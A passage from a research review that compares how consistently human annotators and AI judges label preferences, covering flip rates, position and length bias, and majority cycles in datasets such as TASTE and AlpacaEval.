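Shvets suggests using the gap between stable boundaries and unstable labels to detect annotations that are presented as human but came from a model. The evidence for such a test is weak because it comes from one expert, who also designed the labels. A person might also forget what the labels mean faster than they lose their sense of where an episode ends, in which case the gap would be smaller after a few days than after several months.

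In both tasks, the person or model assigned categories to a single text rather than judging which of two answers was better, so neither task is preference labelling.

### Rating and ranking the same answers

An older study did use preference data, but it changed the question between the two judgments. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 for individual answers, then direct comparisons of the same answers. They converted the ratings into preferences, so that an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4, and checked whether the two formats gave the same result. They did this for 42,000 pairs with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 500 pairs with people.

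The formats disagreed on 58% of pairs for GPT-3.5-Turbo and on 59.4% for people. (The paper's introduction gives these figures the other way round, but its detailed results support this version.) Most of the disagreements involved ties:

| Result of the two formats | GPT-3.5-Turbo | People |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 14.3% | 27.3% |
| Both a tie | 27.7% | 13.3% |
| A winner in one, a tie in the other | 49.1% | 45.0% |
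| Opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

When ratings and comparisons both produced a winner, the winners differed 38% of the time for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 34% for people. Across all pairs, the two formats agreed 42% of the time for the model and 41% for people. Unrelated ratings and comparisons would have agreed 38% and 33% of the time, given how often each verdict occurred, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.06 for the model and 0.11 for people.

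These figures measure disagreement between formats, so they aren't flip rates. A coarse scale alone creates many ties, since two answers rated 6 count as equal even if one is slightly better. For people, the figure also includes differences between individuals, because 13 people rated the answers and a different 13 compared them.

However, the comparisons do include a repeat for the model, because the researchers ran every pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdict changed. Their prompt told GPT-3.5-Turbo to pick one of the two answers and gave no option for a tie, yet 47% of its comparisons were recorded as ties. The model apparently reversed its preference on almost half of the pairs when the order changed, even at temperature 0.

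The format also affected which chatbot looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from the same chatbot. When people compared the picks with another chatbot's answers, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers individually, the increases were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively.

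### What a fair comparison needs

The 18% for Yagubyan's judges and the 32% of choices that people failed to repeat in the three-day retest don't show that AI judges are steadier, because the two studies used different pairs and the difficulty of the pairs has a large effect. The average flip rate in the AI study was 2.9% on the 14 steadiest questions and 23.6% on the other 15. It would have been about 5% with nine steady questions for every unsteady one, and about 22% with the opposite mix.

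Agreement between people depends on the material too. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the ratings of nine people had an average correlation of 0.97. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), pairs of annotators comparing research ideas gave exactly the same verdict only 44% of the time.

To compare how consistent people and AI judges are, researchers should give both the same repeated items, so that both face the same mix of hard and easy pairs. The same person has to make both judgments, with enough time or other work in between to forget the first. If the gap is too long, the person's views may change. Models should run at the temperature used in practice. Researchers should measure repeats that keep the two answers in the same order separately from repeats that swap them, and ideally do the same for people.

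| Study | Same items for people and models | Same person repeats | Control for memory | Temperature and order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuzman and Ljubešić | Yes | Yes, one person | Earlier labels hidden | Single texts, so no answer order |
| Shvets | Yes | Yes, one person | Weeks to months between runs | Default settings, no answer order |
| Bansal and colleagues | Yes, for 500 pairs | No | Different people for each format | Temperature 0, both orders |
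| Yagubyan | No people | No | Not needed | Temperatures 1 and 0, random order |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Yes | No | Not needed | Temperature 0.6, same prompt |

The two studies in which a person actually repeated items found the models steadier, but each had only one human participant and neither involved preferences. None of the five studies had people and models repeat the same preference comparisons.

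Researchers sometimes use agreement between different people in place of data on how often one person repeats a judgment. Yagubyan compares the AI judges' 86% agreement with their own most common verdict to reported agreement between people, which was 81% on MT-Bench and 66% on Chatbot Arena. People also differ in taste, so this comparison makes each person look less consistent than they are. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) has a similar limitation. To get a human baseline for their consistency tests, its researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different annotators, so that nobody could rely on memory. The result therefore doesn't measure whether one person would repeat a judgment. The researchers estimated that running their full set of tests with human experts would cost about $82,000 and take 100 days, which helps explain why such data are rare.

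### A steady judge can be wrong

A judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict every time it sees a pair in the same order. But if the better answer is equally likely to be in either position, the judge is right only half the time.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found milder versions of this among 21 AI judges run at temperature 0. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a test-retest reliability above 0.95, but on MT-Bench their verdicts were 19 and 12.5 percentage points away from an even split between the two positions. Qwen 3 8B therefore gave 69% of its verdicts to one position. Leaving ties aside, this is possible only if that position won in both orders on at least 38% of pairs. Qwen 3 8B would therefore repeat nearly all its verdicts in a retest with the order fixed, but would pick the other answer on at least 38% of pairs if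 the order were swapped.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no such bias and were within half a point of an even split. A judge with an even split can still change its verdicts when the order is swapped, because reversals in favor of the first position can cancel out reversals in favor of the second. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, the newer Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict in both orders only 72% to 76% of the time when it judged research ideas on significance and clarity.

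Norman and colleagues also used JudgeBench, whose labels mark the objectively correct answer. Qwen 3 8B matched 64.5% of those labels and Claude Opus 4.6 matched 95.6%, so Qwen 3 8B was evidently not a good judge of correctness despite its high test-retest reliability.

When a developer combines enough verdicts, a judge that makes random errors can be more useful than a steadier judge that repeats the same ones. Suppose two judges are each right 80% of the time. The first has a 20% chance of error on every pair, independently on each run, so its flip rate is 32%. The second is always wrong on the same 20% of pairs, so its flip rate is zero. In a majority vote over 11 runs, the first judge's error rate falls to about 1%, while the second's stays at 20%.

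Real AI judges seem closer to the steady one. Haldar and Hockenmaier had their three models check whether summaries contradicted the original articles, and compared single runs with a majority vote over three runs. Qwen 3's accuracy, averaged over the two possible labels, rose from 79.4% to 80.6%. If the model had been equally likely to err on every summary, independently on each run, the vote would have raised its accuracy to about 89%. So most of the errors must have been on summaries that the model tended to misjudge every time. With random sampling turned off, which makes every run give the same output, accuracy was 79.2%, almost the same as for a single run with sampling.

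For the same reason, a judge's agreement with its own majority can't show how many of its verdicts are correct. Yagubyan estimates that a single run of a 100-question benchmark would contain about 14 "incorrect" outcomes, falling to about 5 with 11 runs per question. "Incorrect" here means different from the judge's own most common verdict over 50 runs, which may itself be wrong.

### Cheap labels and repeated biases

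Cost is the most obvious argument for AI labels. Bansal and colleagues paid $600 for 46,500 comparisons by GPT-3.5-Turbo, each in both orders, or about 1.3 cents per pair. They paid $1,000 for 6,000 human ratings and comparisons, or about 17 cents each. Kuzman and Ljubešić labelled 29,000 articles with GPT-4o in about six hours for roughly €230. At these prices a developer can repeat every comparison several times to reduce random errors, and rerun the whole process later to check it.

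AI judges can also match human majorities nearly as well as another person does. In *Peering Through Preferences*, four people compared each of the 500 pairs, and the researchers used the majority verdict of three of them as the standard. The fourth person's agreement with that standard was 62.7%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's was 60.5%, counting half a match when only one of the two verdicts was a tie.

Haldar and Hockenmaier found a wider gap on MT-Bench, where people matched the human majority 82.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% for Qwen 3, 67.1% for GPT-4, 66.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 55.6% for Llama 3.1. Among the three models they ran repeatedly, the steadier ones also matched the human majority more often. Random error would produce this pattern, since it lowers both steadiness and agreement with the majority. Norman and colleagues report agreement of 79% to 85% on the same benchmark for their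 21 judges, but they left out every comparison that people had labelled a tie, which makes agreement easier.

The main argument against AI labels is that one model brings the same biases to every label, while a large group of annotators has many different biases, some of which cancel out. Yagubyan tested a simple source of shared bias by rewording the instructions without changing their meaning. On ten questions, with 20 runs per wording, the most common verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of those verdicts were probably close enough to change by chance. But if the wording did matter, it would affect every label made with that prompt.

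Adding a second AI judge may help less than adding a second person. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 gave exactly the same verdict on 82% of comparisons, while each matched human annotators about 64% of the time. Much of the difference came from ties, since direct contradictions made up 10% or less of comparisons in every pairing. The two models may agree because both are good judges or because they share biases, and we can't tell which from their agreement rate alone.

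## Triples: how often human preference datasets contain cycles

Researchers can find cycles within one person's verdicts only if that person judged all three pairs in a triple separately. They can also use rankings to find majority cycles, as long as several people ranked the same answers.

### Which datasets allow a test

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) describes why several datasets of AI-generated images are hard to check for cycles. The training data for HPSv2, a model that scores images, have only one annotator per pair, so there are no majorities to check. ImageReward's annotators ranked four to nine images per prompt, which rules out individual cycles, and the public version doesn't identify who made each ranking. DesignPref has 12,000 comparisons of interface designs by 20 identified designers, but the data had not been released when *TASTE* was written. HPSv2's much smaller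 test set is more useful, because ten people judged the images for each of its 400 prompts.

Zhu and colleagues built TASTE, a dataset of AI-generated graphic design, to make both tests possible. Ten professional designers, recruited through the freelance network Contra, worked in two groups of five to judge images from four generators. One group judged overall preference, mood and tone, visual hierarchy, color harmony and typography. The other judged overall preference and how well the image followed the written description in its colors, layout and text. Each of the nine criteria had its own 80 prompts for designs such as posters, logos and invitations.

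For each prompt, the designers saw the four images two at a time, without knowing which generator had made them, and clicked "I prefer left" or "I prefer right". Four images form six pairs and four triples.

### No cycles within one designer's verdicts

Zhu and colleagues report that the released data contain no intransitive triples within any designer's judgments. Five designers judged each of 720 prompts, giving 14,400 triples. If designers had misjudged one pair in a thousand, independently, about 14 of those triples would be cyclic. At the 20% error rate implied by the three-day retest of chatbot answers, about 2,300 would be cyclic.

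Memory probably helped, since a designer spent less than two and a half minutes on each prompt and saw every image several times. But memory alone doesn't easily explain a complete absence of cycles. Zhu and colleagues write that designers kept choosing "until their ranking was settled", so the software may have stopped showing pairs once it could infer the full order. If a designer chose A over B and B over C, such software would never show A against C, so it couldn't record a cycle. Elsewhere, though, Zhu and colleagues describe each designer as making all six comparisons. They may instead have looked for cycles in the rankings they derived from the verdicts, and a ranking can't contain a cycle. The result is therefore weak evidence that individual designers have no cyclic preferences.

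### Majority cycles among five designers

Zhu and colleagues analyzed cycle rates in the five designers' majority preferences. For each prompt, they took the majority verdict on every pair of images and checked whether any three images formed a cycle.

To find out how often this would happen by chance, they simulated 200,000 prompts. For each prompt, five imaginary designers each picked one of the 24 possible orders of four images at random. The majority verdicts contained a cycle 21.1% of the time.

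This is a rate per prompt. For any one triple, five random rankings produce a cycle 6.9% of the time. That is well below the 25% produced by coin tosses, because each imaginary designer's ranking is consistent. If the designers tossed a coin for every pair instead, 62.5% of prompts would contain a cycle.

| Group and criterion | Prompts with a majority cycle, out of 80 | Rate | Average agreement between two designers |
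|---|---|---|---|
| Style: overall preference | 12 | 15.0% | 58% |
| Style: mood and tone | 10 | 12.5% | 57% |
| Style: visual hierarchy | 7 | 8.8% | 56% |
| Style: color harmony | 11 | 13.8% | 55% |
| Style: typography | 6 | 7.5% | 56% |
| Description: overall preference | 12 | 15.0% | 58% |
| Description: color accuracy | 9 | 11.3% | 57% |
| Description: spatial accuracy | 12 | 15.0% | 59% |
| Description: typography | 5 | 6.3% | 61% |

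The agreement column gives the share of image pairs that two designers ranked in the same order, converted from the paper's Kendall's tau. Random rankings would agree on 50% of pairs.

All nine cycle rates are below the 21.1% expected by chance, and those for both typography criteria, visual hierarchy and color accuracy are significantly below it. With nine tests, one or two could pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, and only the two typography results are clearly strong enough to remain significant after correcting for this. But the combined result leaves little doubt that cycles are less common than chance would produce, since 84 of 720 prompts (11.7%) had a cycle, compared with an expected 152 or so.

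A set of four images with a cycle has one or two cyclic triples. The 84 prompts therefore contain between 84 and 168 cyclic triples, or 2.9% to 5.8% of all triples.

These cycles also depended on very close votes. A designer with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three verdicts in a cycle, so five such designers can cast at most ten votes for those verdicts. Each verdict needs at least three votes for a majority, so the votes must be 3–2 on all three pairs, or 3–2 on two pairs and 4–1 on the third. If one designer in the majority on a 3–2 pair switched sides, the cycle would disappear. Close votes were common in TASTE, where the designers split 3–2 on 47% of pairs.

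By the same argument, if everyone in a group of any size has a consistent ranking, the three majorities in a cycle can't average more than two thirds.

### Photos, sushi and films

For comparison, Zhu and colleagues repeatedly drew four items and five people from three older datasets and applied the same test.

| Data | Cycle rate | Average agreement between two people |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 test set, images from four generators | 6.0% | 65% |
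| Sushi, rankings of ten kinds | 10.7% | 57% |
| MovieLens, film ratings | 14.6% | 61% |
| TASTE, all criteria | 11.7% | 58% |
| Random rankings | 21.1% | 50% |

HPSv2 has the highest agreement and the fewest cycles, but its cycle rate covers only four of the nine image generators in the test set. Zhu and colleagues kept the four that people ranked highest on average. One generator's average rank was 1.59 and another's was 2.59, so people often agreed on which was better. Other sets of four might produce more or fewer cycles.

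More agreement doesn't always mean fewer cycles. People agreed more about films than about sushi, but majority preferences formed cycles more often for films. The film data began as ratings from 1 to 5, so the strict rankings depend partly on how the researchers broke ties between films that a person had rated the same.

None of these three rates describes individual inconsistency, because Zhu and colleagues converted all three datasets to a ranking per person before counting.

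### A weak shared order or rival factions

Zhu and colleagues considered two explanations for why the designers disagreed so often. The designers might broadly share an order of preference but each depart from it at random, or they might belong to factions, each with its own consistent taste. Zhu and colleagues argue that a shared order makes cycles rarer than chance, while factions make them more common. Since all nine rates are below chance, they conclude that the designers have a weak shared order and rule out factions.

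The part of this argument about shared orders is sound. If most people tend to prefer A to B and B to C, the majority will usually follow that order, even if each person often departs from it.

But factions don't always produce extra cycles. Suppose three designers always share one ranking and the other two share an unrelated one. The larger faction wins every vote, so there are no cycles. If the members of each faction also vary somewhat at random, the cycle rate would be between zero and 21%, as it is in TASTE.

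Three factions don't necessarily raise the rate above chance either. With two designers in each of two factions and one in the third, any two factions can outvote the remaining one, so the group behaves like three voters. If the three rankings are unrelated, 17% of prompts have a cycle, less than with five random rankings. Two designers would agree on 60% of pairs on average, within the range in TASTE. Factions raise the rate above chance only if their rankings tend to form a circle, as when one prefers A over B over C, another B over C over A, and the third C over A over B.

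The low cycle rates therefore rule out that circular arrangement as a common pattern, but not factions in general. A better test for factions would be whether the same designers consistently side with each other across prompts. Zhu and colleagues calculated agreement for every pair of designers. One designer in the style group belonged to the most-disagreeing pair on all five criteria, and one in the description group did so on three of four. That looks more like a single outlier in each group than two equal camps, but their charts show only each designer's average agreement with the other four.

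The distinction affects what kind of model to train. Zhu and colleagues recommend training a model that gives each image one score, with more weight on pairs where the designers agreed, since they see no factions for a more complex model to learn. Yet in their experiments, a model that looked at both images together predicted 61.1% of verdicts, against 58.3% for the best model that scored each image separately. Accuracy rose most on 3–2 splits, from 55.8% to 60.2%, and fell slightly on unanimous pairs. The gain may come from cycles, since a model that compares images directly can represent them and majority cycles always involve 3–2 splits. It may also come from comparing details, such as which image had more legible text. Accuracy on the cyclic triples alone would help distinguish between the two explanations.

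### Why more answers mean more cycles

A chatbot can write thousands of answers to one prompt, far more than the four images in TASTE. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches one as the number of answers grows. They assume at least three annotators, each of whom independently draws a strict ranking of all the answers, with no ties or individual cycles.

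The proof covers two ways of drawing the rankings. In one, every possible ranking is equally likely, as in the simulation for TASTE. The other, called the Luce model, gives each answer a positive weight. An annotator picks a favorite with probability proportional to the weights, then picks the next answer from those remaining in the same way, until all are ranked. With weights of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, an annotator picks A first with probability 4/7 and then B with probability 2/3, so the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 38%. For the proof to apply, the weights must stay between two fixed positive limits, however many answers there are.

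For n answers, both versions of the theorem have the form

P(at least one majority cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ exp(−c₂ n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. In the Luce version, these depend on the number of annotators and the limits on the weights.

Checking triples is enough to detect cycles of any length. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cyclic triple. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Repeating this step shortens any longer cycle to three answers.

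The probability of at least one cycle grows with the number of answers because more answers form more triples. With five annotators and random rankings, each triple has a 6.9% chance of being cyclic, and triples that share no answers are independent. Thirty answers can be split into ten such triples, which have a 51% chance of including at least one cycle. For 150 answers, split into fifty triples, the chance is 97%. The true probabilities are higher because the answers also form many other triples. The expected share of triples that are cyclic remains 6.9% however many answers there are.

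As the number of answers grows, a set can become almost certain to contain a cycle even while the share of triples that are cyclic falls. Ten answers form 120 triples and a hundred form 161,700, so if the rate fell from 10% to 1%, the average number of cyclic triples would still rise from 12 to 1,617. The theorem is therefore consistent with the low rates per triple in TASTE, and it doesn't predict that most comparisons among real answers are cyclic.

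Liu, Long and colleagues conclude that, with high probability, a reward model can't accurately capture human preferences when there are many answers. In the Luce model, however, the cycles arise only because there are few annotators. With the weights above, a randomly chosen person prefers A to B with probability 4/(4 + 2), or 67%, B to C with the same probability, and A to C with probability 80%. This is exactly the Bradley-Terry model, with each answer's score equal to the logarithm of its weight. The population as a whole therefore has no cycle, and one score per answer describes its preferences perfectly, but those scores can't match every majority in a small sample of people.

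Adding annotators makes these cycles disappear if the answers stay the same and have different weights. The theorem applies when the number of annotators is fixed and more answers are added within a limited range of weights. More and more answers are then almost equally good, and a small panel's vote between two such answers is close to random.

Real populations could still have majority cycles that don't disappear with more annotators. If a third of people hold each of the three rankings in the circular example above, every majority in the cycle is two thirds, however many people vote. The theorem doesn't show how often human preferences have that structure. Liu, Long and colleagues randomly drew the shares of people holding each of the six possible rankings of three answers, and found a cycle in about 6% of draws. They treated every mix of rankings as equally likely, so the figure isn't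 an estimate for real people.

A group can also have a favorite answer even when its preferences contain a cycle. In another of their examples, three answers form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. When five people rank four answers at random, about a third of the cases with a cycle still have such a winner. Under the same assumptions as before, Liu, Long and colleagues prove that the probability of a winner approaches zero as answers are added, but much more slowly than the probability of no cycle. With five annotators, multiplying the number of answers by eight cuts the probability of a winner to roughly a quarter of its previous value.

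### What claims of intransitivity rest on

Researchers sometimes cite intransitive human preferences as a reason to replace or extend the usual training methods. Evidence of intransitivity could come from psychology experiments, disagreement between annotators, constructed examples or counts of observed cycles, and each kind supports different conclusions. For example, the choices between gambles that Birnbaum reanalyzed show that some individuals have cyclic preferences, but not how common such preferences are when people compare chatbot answers.

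Liu, Long and colleagues write that many real-world preferences are cyclic. They support this with an example of three equal groups and Gehrlein's 2006 book on the Condorcet paradox. For cycles in real data, they cite a 2001 paper by Kurrild-Klitgaard, which is about voters. An election with a few well-known candidates may produce cycles for different reasons than a comparison of chatbot answers, where people can have similar tastes and still make mistakes.

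In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a paper on a family of reward models, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) call human preferences "inherently diverse and often conflicting" because people weigh tone, detail, helpfulness and harmlessness differently. Such disagreement between people can produce a majority cycle but doesn't have to. If 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, they will often disagree, but the majority will always rank the answers from shortest to longest.

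Their experiments also show that conflicting labels can have a simpler cause. They discarded about 14 million of 40 million preference pairs during filtering, then swapped the labels on some of the discarded pairs and added them back. Their best reward model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6, so many of the original labels were probably wrong, or at least at odds with the preferences those benchmarks measure. Each record compares only two answers, so the improvement is not evidence of cycles.

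The most direct claim comes from *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a method for training chatbots and image generators. Its abstract mentions "the intransitive preferences we frequently see in practice". The main text cites a 2024 paper by Swamy and colleagues when explaining that the method can be extended to such preferences, but *REBEL* doesn't count any cycles itself.

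Cycles also could not have appeared in the feedback Gao and colleagues used for their main experiments, because a reward model gave every output a single score. This was true for all three tasks they trained models on: writing summaries, holding conversations and generating images. They leave open whether their method would benefit from a model that judges pairs directly, whose preferences could form a cycle.

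## Triples: how often AI judges reason in a circle

AI judges are easier than people to test for cycles, because a researcher can have one judge compare every pair of answers to hundreds of prompts. Xu, Ruis and colleagues did this in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) with AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts that developers use to rank chatbots. AlpacaEval normally compares each chatbot's answers with those of a single baseline, GPT-4-Turbo, and ranks the chatbots by win rate. This assumes that if one chatbot does better against the baseline than another, it would also win a direct comparison between the two.

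### Cycles and near-ties

Xu and colleagues took three chatbots at a time and had a judge compare their answers to each prompt in pairs, so each prompt provided one triple. The judges were GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo at temperature 0. For each pair, the researchers averaged the probability the judge gave each answer over four calls, two with the answers in each order. They counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

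With ties, verdicts can conflict without forming a cycle. For example, A may beat B and B may beat C while A ties with C. Three comparisons with three possible outcomes each give 27 possible patterns. Thirteen fit a ranking that allows ties, two are cycles, and the other 12 are conflicts that involve at least one tie. The paper's headline rates count all 14 inconsistent patterns. An appendix repeats the analysis without the tie band, treating any average above 50% as a win, so its rates count only cycles.

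| Chatbots compared | GPT-4-Turbo: all conflicts | GPT-4-Turbo: cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo: all conflicts | GPT-3.5-Turbo: cycles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B (far apart) | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (last two close) | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Yi 34B, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B (first two close) | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
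| Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 (all close) | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's conflict rates are close to the 25% that coin tosses would produce, but that figure counts only true cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo often chose an answer by its position, so its averages over the two orders clustered around 50% and many pairs were ties. A triple counts as a conflict if two of its pairs tie and the third falls just outside the range counted as a tie. If 92% of pairs tied and the rest were random wins, 21% of triples would be conflicts, nearly all of them with two ties and one win.

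Without the band, GPT-3.5-Turbo had about as few cycles as GPT-4-Turbo, but that doesn't make it a good judge. Xu and colleagues suggest that once judging each pair in both orders cancels out its position bias, its remaining preferences follow other fixed biases, such as favoring long answers. A judge that always prefers the longer answer produces no cycles, even when the longer answer is worse.

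GPT-4-Turbo's judgments had the most conflicts and cycles when all three chatbots were closely matched. The same pattern held across every triple among 20 chatbots. Random error would also produce this pattern, since a judge makes more mistakes when two answers are almost equally good.

Counting conflicts ignores how large each one is. If a judge firmly prefers A to B and B to C, a 49% probability for A over C counts as a cycle, just as 0% would. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured the size of the inconsistency, using the Bradley-Terry model. If the judge gives A a 73% chance against B, and B a 73% chance against C, the model predicts 88% for A against C. If the judge gives A only 60% against C, there is no cycle, but the probability is well below the prediction. The measure predicts each of the three probabilities from the other two and averages the gaps, so it is zero when all three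 fit the model.

On this measure, GPT-4-Turbo scored between 0.11 and 0.14, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored about 0.26. The difference seems to come more from position bias than from circular reasoning. The formula calculates the gaps before averaging over the two orders, so a judge that strongly favors the first position gets a high score even if its averaged verdicts are perfectly consistent.

### How much comes from position bias

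Xu and colleagues split the prompts into two groups to separate position bias from other causes. In the first group, the judge favored the same answer in both orders for all three pairs. In the second, at least one verdict changed with the order. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the three close chatbots, only one of the 217 prompts in the first group had a conflict (0.5%), compared with 67 of the 588 in the second (11.4%). For GPT-3.5-Turbo, more than 96% of prompts were in the second group.

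The split probably exaggerates the effect of position bias. On prompts where the order of the answers makes no difference, one answer is likely to be clearly better, so a judge should make fewer mistakes of every kind.

A more direct test keeps the prompts the same and changes how it presents the answers to the judge. Averaging over both answer orders gave GPT-4-Turbo 17% to 44% fewer conflicts than a single call in a random order. The reduction was smallest for the three close chatbots. Averaging slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's conflicts because it turned many of the model's verdicts into ties.

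Xu and colleagues attribute the conflicts that position bias can't explain to the judge's own criteria. A judge might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity, and C to A for completeness. One case among 217 prompts is weak evidence for this. The best evidence comes from a version of the experiment in which the judge wrote out its reasoning and followed a checklist. There, the judge gave the same verdicts in both orders on 268 prompts, and five of those (1.9%) still had a conflict.

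### Step-by-step reasoning and permission to declare ties

That version was one of six ways the researchers instructed GPT-4-Turbo to judge the three close chatbots. The checklists were yes-or-no questions that GPT-4-Turbo had written for each prompt.

| Instructions to the judge | Prompts with the same verdicts in both orders | Conflicts, with the tie band | Conflicts, without the band |
|---|---|---|---|
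| Choose directly | 217 | 68 (8.4%) | 23 (2.9%) |
| Choose directly, with a checklist | 227 | 64 (8.0%) | 23 (2.9%) |
| Reason step by step | 301 | 153 (19.0%) | 47 (5.8%) |
| Reason step by step, with a checklist | 268 | 177 (22.0%) | 52 (6.5%) |
| Reason step by step, ties allowed | 210 | 144 (17.9%) | 92 (11.4%) |
| Reason step by step, with a checklist, ties allowed | 181 | 193 (24.0%) | 139 (17.3%) |

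Step-by-step reasoning made the judge less sensitive to the order of the answers but roughly doubled its conflicts. The scoring method may explain part of the increase. After writing out its reasoning, a judge tends to commit fully to one answer. If it picks a different answer in each order, the two verdicts average almost exactly 50%. The tie band then records a tie, which can create a conflict. Without the band, a tiny difference decides the winner, almost at random.

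Letting the judge declare ties also increased most of these conflict counts. Without the tie band, conflicts rose from 47 to 92 for step-by-step reasoning, and from 52 to 139 when the judge also had a checklist. With the band, they rose only when the judge had a checklist and fell slightly when it didn't. A declared tie can create a conflict even without the band, so the judge's own ties probably account for much of the increase in the last column, and the result doesn't show that true cycles became more common.

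A checklist without step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference.

### No cycles in the averages, but unstable rankings

Xu and colleagues then averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all 805 prompts to get a win rate for every pair of the 20 chatbots. None of the 1,140 triples of chatbots formed a cycle. Cycles on single prompts were rare, and the consistent verdicts outweighed them. When the researchers called the judge once per comparison, with the two answers in random order, they did find a cycle in which Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi 34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5 72B.

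The rankings still depended heavily on the baseline. The researchers used each of the 20 chatbots in turn as the baseline and ranked all 20 by their win rates against it. Only four of the 20 chatbots had the same rank in every list. When any two lists were compared, an average of 61% of the chatbots had the same rank in both.

Both results can hold because rankings can change with the baseline even when there are no cycles. Suppose P beats Q 52% of the time, P beats R 60% of the time, and Q beats R 63% of the time. There is no cycle, and P is best in direct comparisons. But with R as the baseline, Q ranks above P because it beats R more often. For every baseline to give the same order, the win rates must be consistent in size as well as direction, as they are in the Bradley-Terry model.

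A milder version of this occurred in the data. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their direct comparisons, but GPT-4-Turbo won 72% against Claude 3 Opus, while GPT-4o won 68%. GPT-4-Turbo therefore ranks ahead of GPT-4o when Claude 3 Opus is the baseline, but the two tie when either of them is the baseline. GPT-4-Turbo was also the judge, so a preference for its own answers may have affected its results.

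Counting how many chatbots keep their exact rank overstates the instability. If each of 20 chatbots swapped places with a neighbor, none would keep its rank, but 180 of the 190 pairs would still be in the same order. Some reordering would also happen by chance, because a win rate based on 805 prompts has a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points.

To avoid relying on a baseline, Xu and colleagues recommend comparing all the chatbots with each other and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.854 with Chatbot Arena's, compared with 0.814 for AlpacaEval's usual method. Correcting for the judge's preference for long answers raised the two correlations to 0.964 and 0.950, respectively, so at least on this measure, length bias mattered more than the choice of baseline.

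Comparing every pair takes many matches, because each chatbot on a list of 20 has to be matched with the 19 others. Xu and colleagues propose a tournament that instead matches each newcomer with about five chatbots of similar estimated strength. Its results agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as those of the full comparison did.

### Later studies and what they count

Later studies have reported rates from 5% to 68%, but most of the spread comes from differences in what they count.

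The highest figure is from Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*. Qwen2.5-Max compared seven chatbots' answers to AlpacaEval questions, with each pair in both orders, and Yu and colleagues recorded a tie whenever the verdict changed with the order. The paper reports non-transitivity of 68% for Qwen2.5-Max and about 82% for the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B. The smaller model's figure fell to about 50% after it was trained on filtered verdicts. These percentages are shares of answers, not of triples. An answer counts if it belongs to a cluster in which a chain of wins or ties leads from every answer to every other, unless every pair in the cluster is tied.

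A single tie can therefore have a large effect. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers consistently, except that its verdict on the best and the worst depends on the order in which it sees them, which counts as a tie. A chain of wins connects the best answer to the worst, and the tie connects the worst back to the best. All seven answers are now in one cluster, so the non-transitivity is 100%. Yet none of the 35 possible triples is a cycle, and only five (14%) have a conflict of the kind that Xu and colleagues counted. The judge also reasoned step by step, which had roughly doubled GPT-4-Turbo's conflicts.

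Liu, Zhang and colleagues (*Voting with the Graph*, 2025) tested newer judges on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models and judges, with four answers per prompt. The share of prompts with at least one cycle among the four answers (their "cycle incidence rate") was 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would have a cycle on 62.5% of prompts.

The judges in that study declared ties on about 8% of pairs, and the researchers left these out instead of treating them as links in a cycle. Ignoring these gaps, a prompt with a cycle has one or two cyclic triples out of four, so the per-prompt rates correspond to 1.3% to 2.5% of triples for GPT-5.2 and 2.1% to 4.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

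Pokharel and colleagues directly measured cycles among triples in their study of housing and emergency care. Three small open models, run at a temperature of 0.1, judged a random 40% of the pairs among 325 to 698 cases. The paper reports coefficients of consistency, which convert to cycle rates of 1.8% to 3.4% for Llama 3 8B and 3.7% to 4.6% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. Qwen2.5 7B's rates were 4.0% to 5.2% on three of the four datasets and fell between those of the other two models on the fourth.

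The cycle rate stayed about the same when Pokharel and colleagues analyzed smaller samples of cases. They drew these samples at random from the same comparisons, so on average a sample has the same share of cyclic triples as the full set, whatever model the judge follows. The flat rate is therefore not evidence that the judges' errors depart from the Bradley-Terry model, although the researchers interpret it that way because the model predicts fewer cycles in longer lists if neighboring items stay equally far apart.

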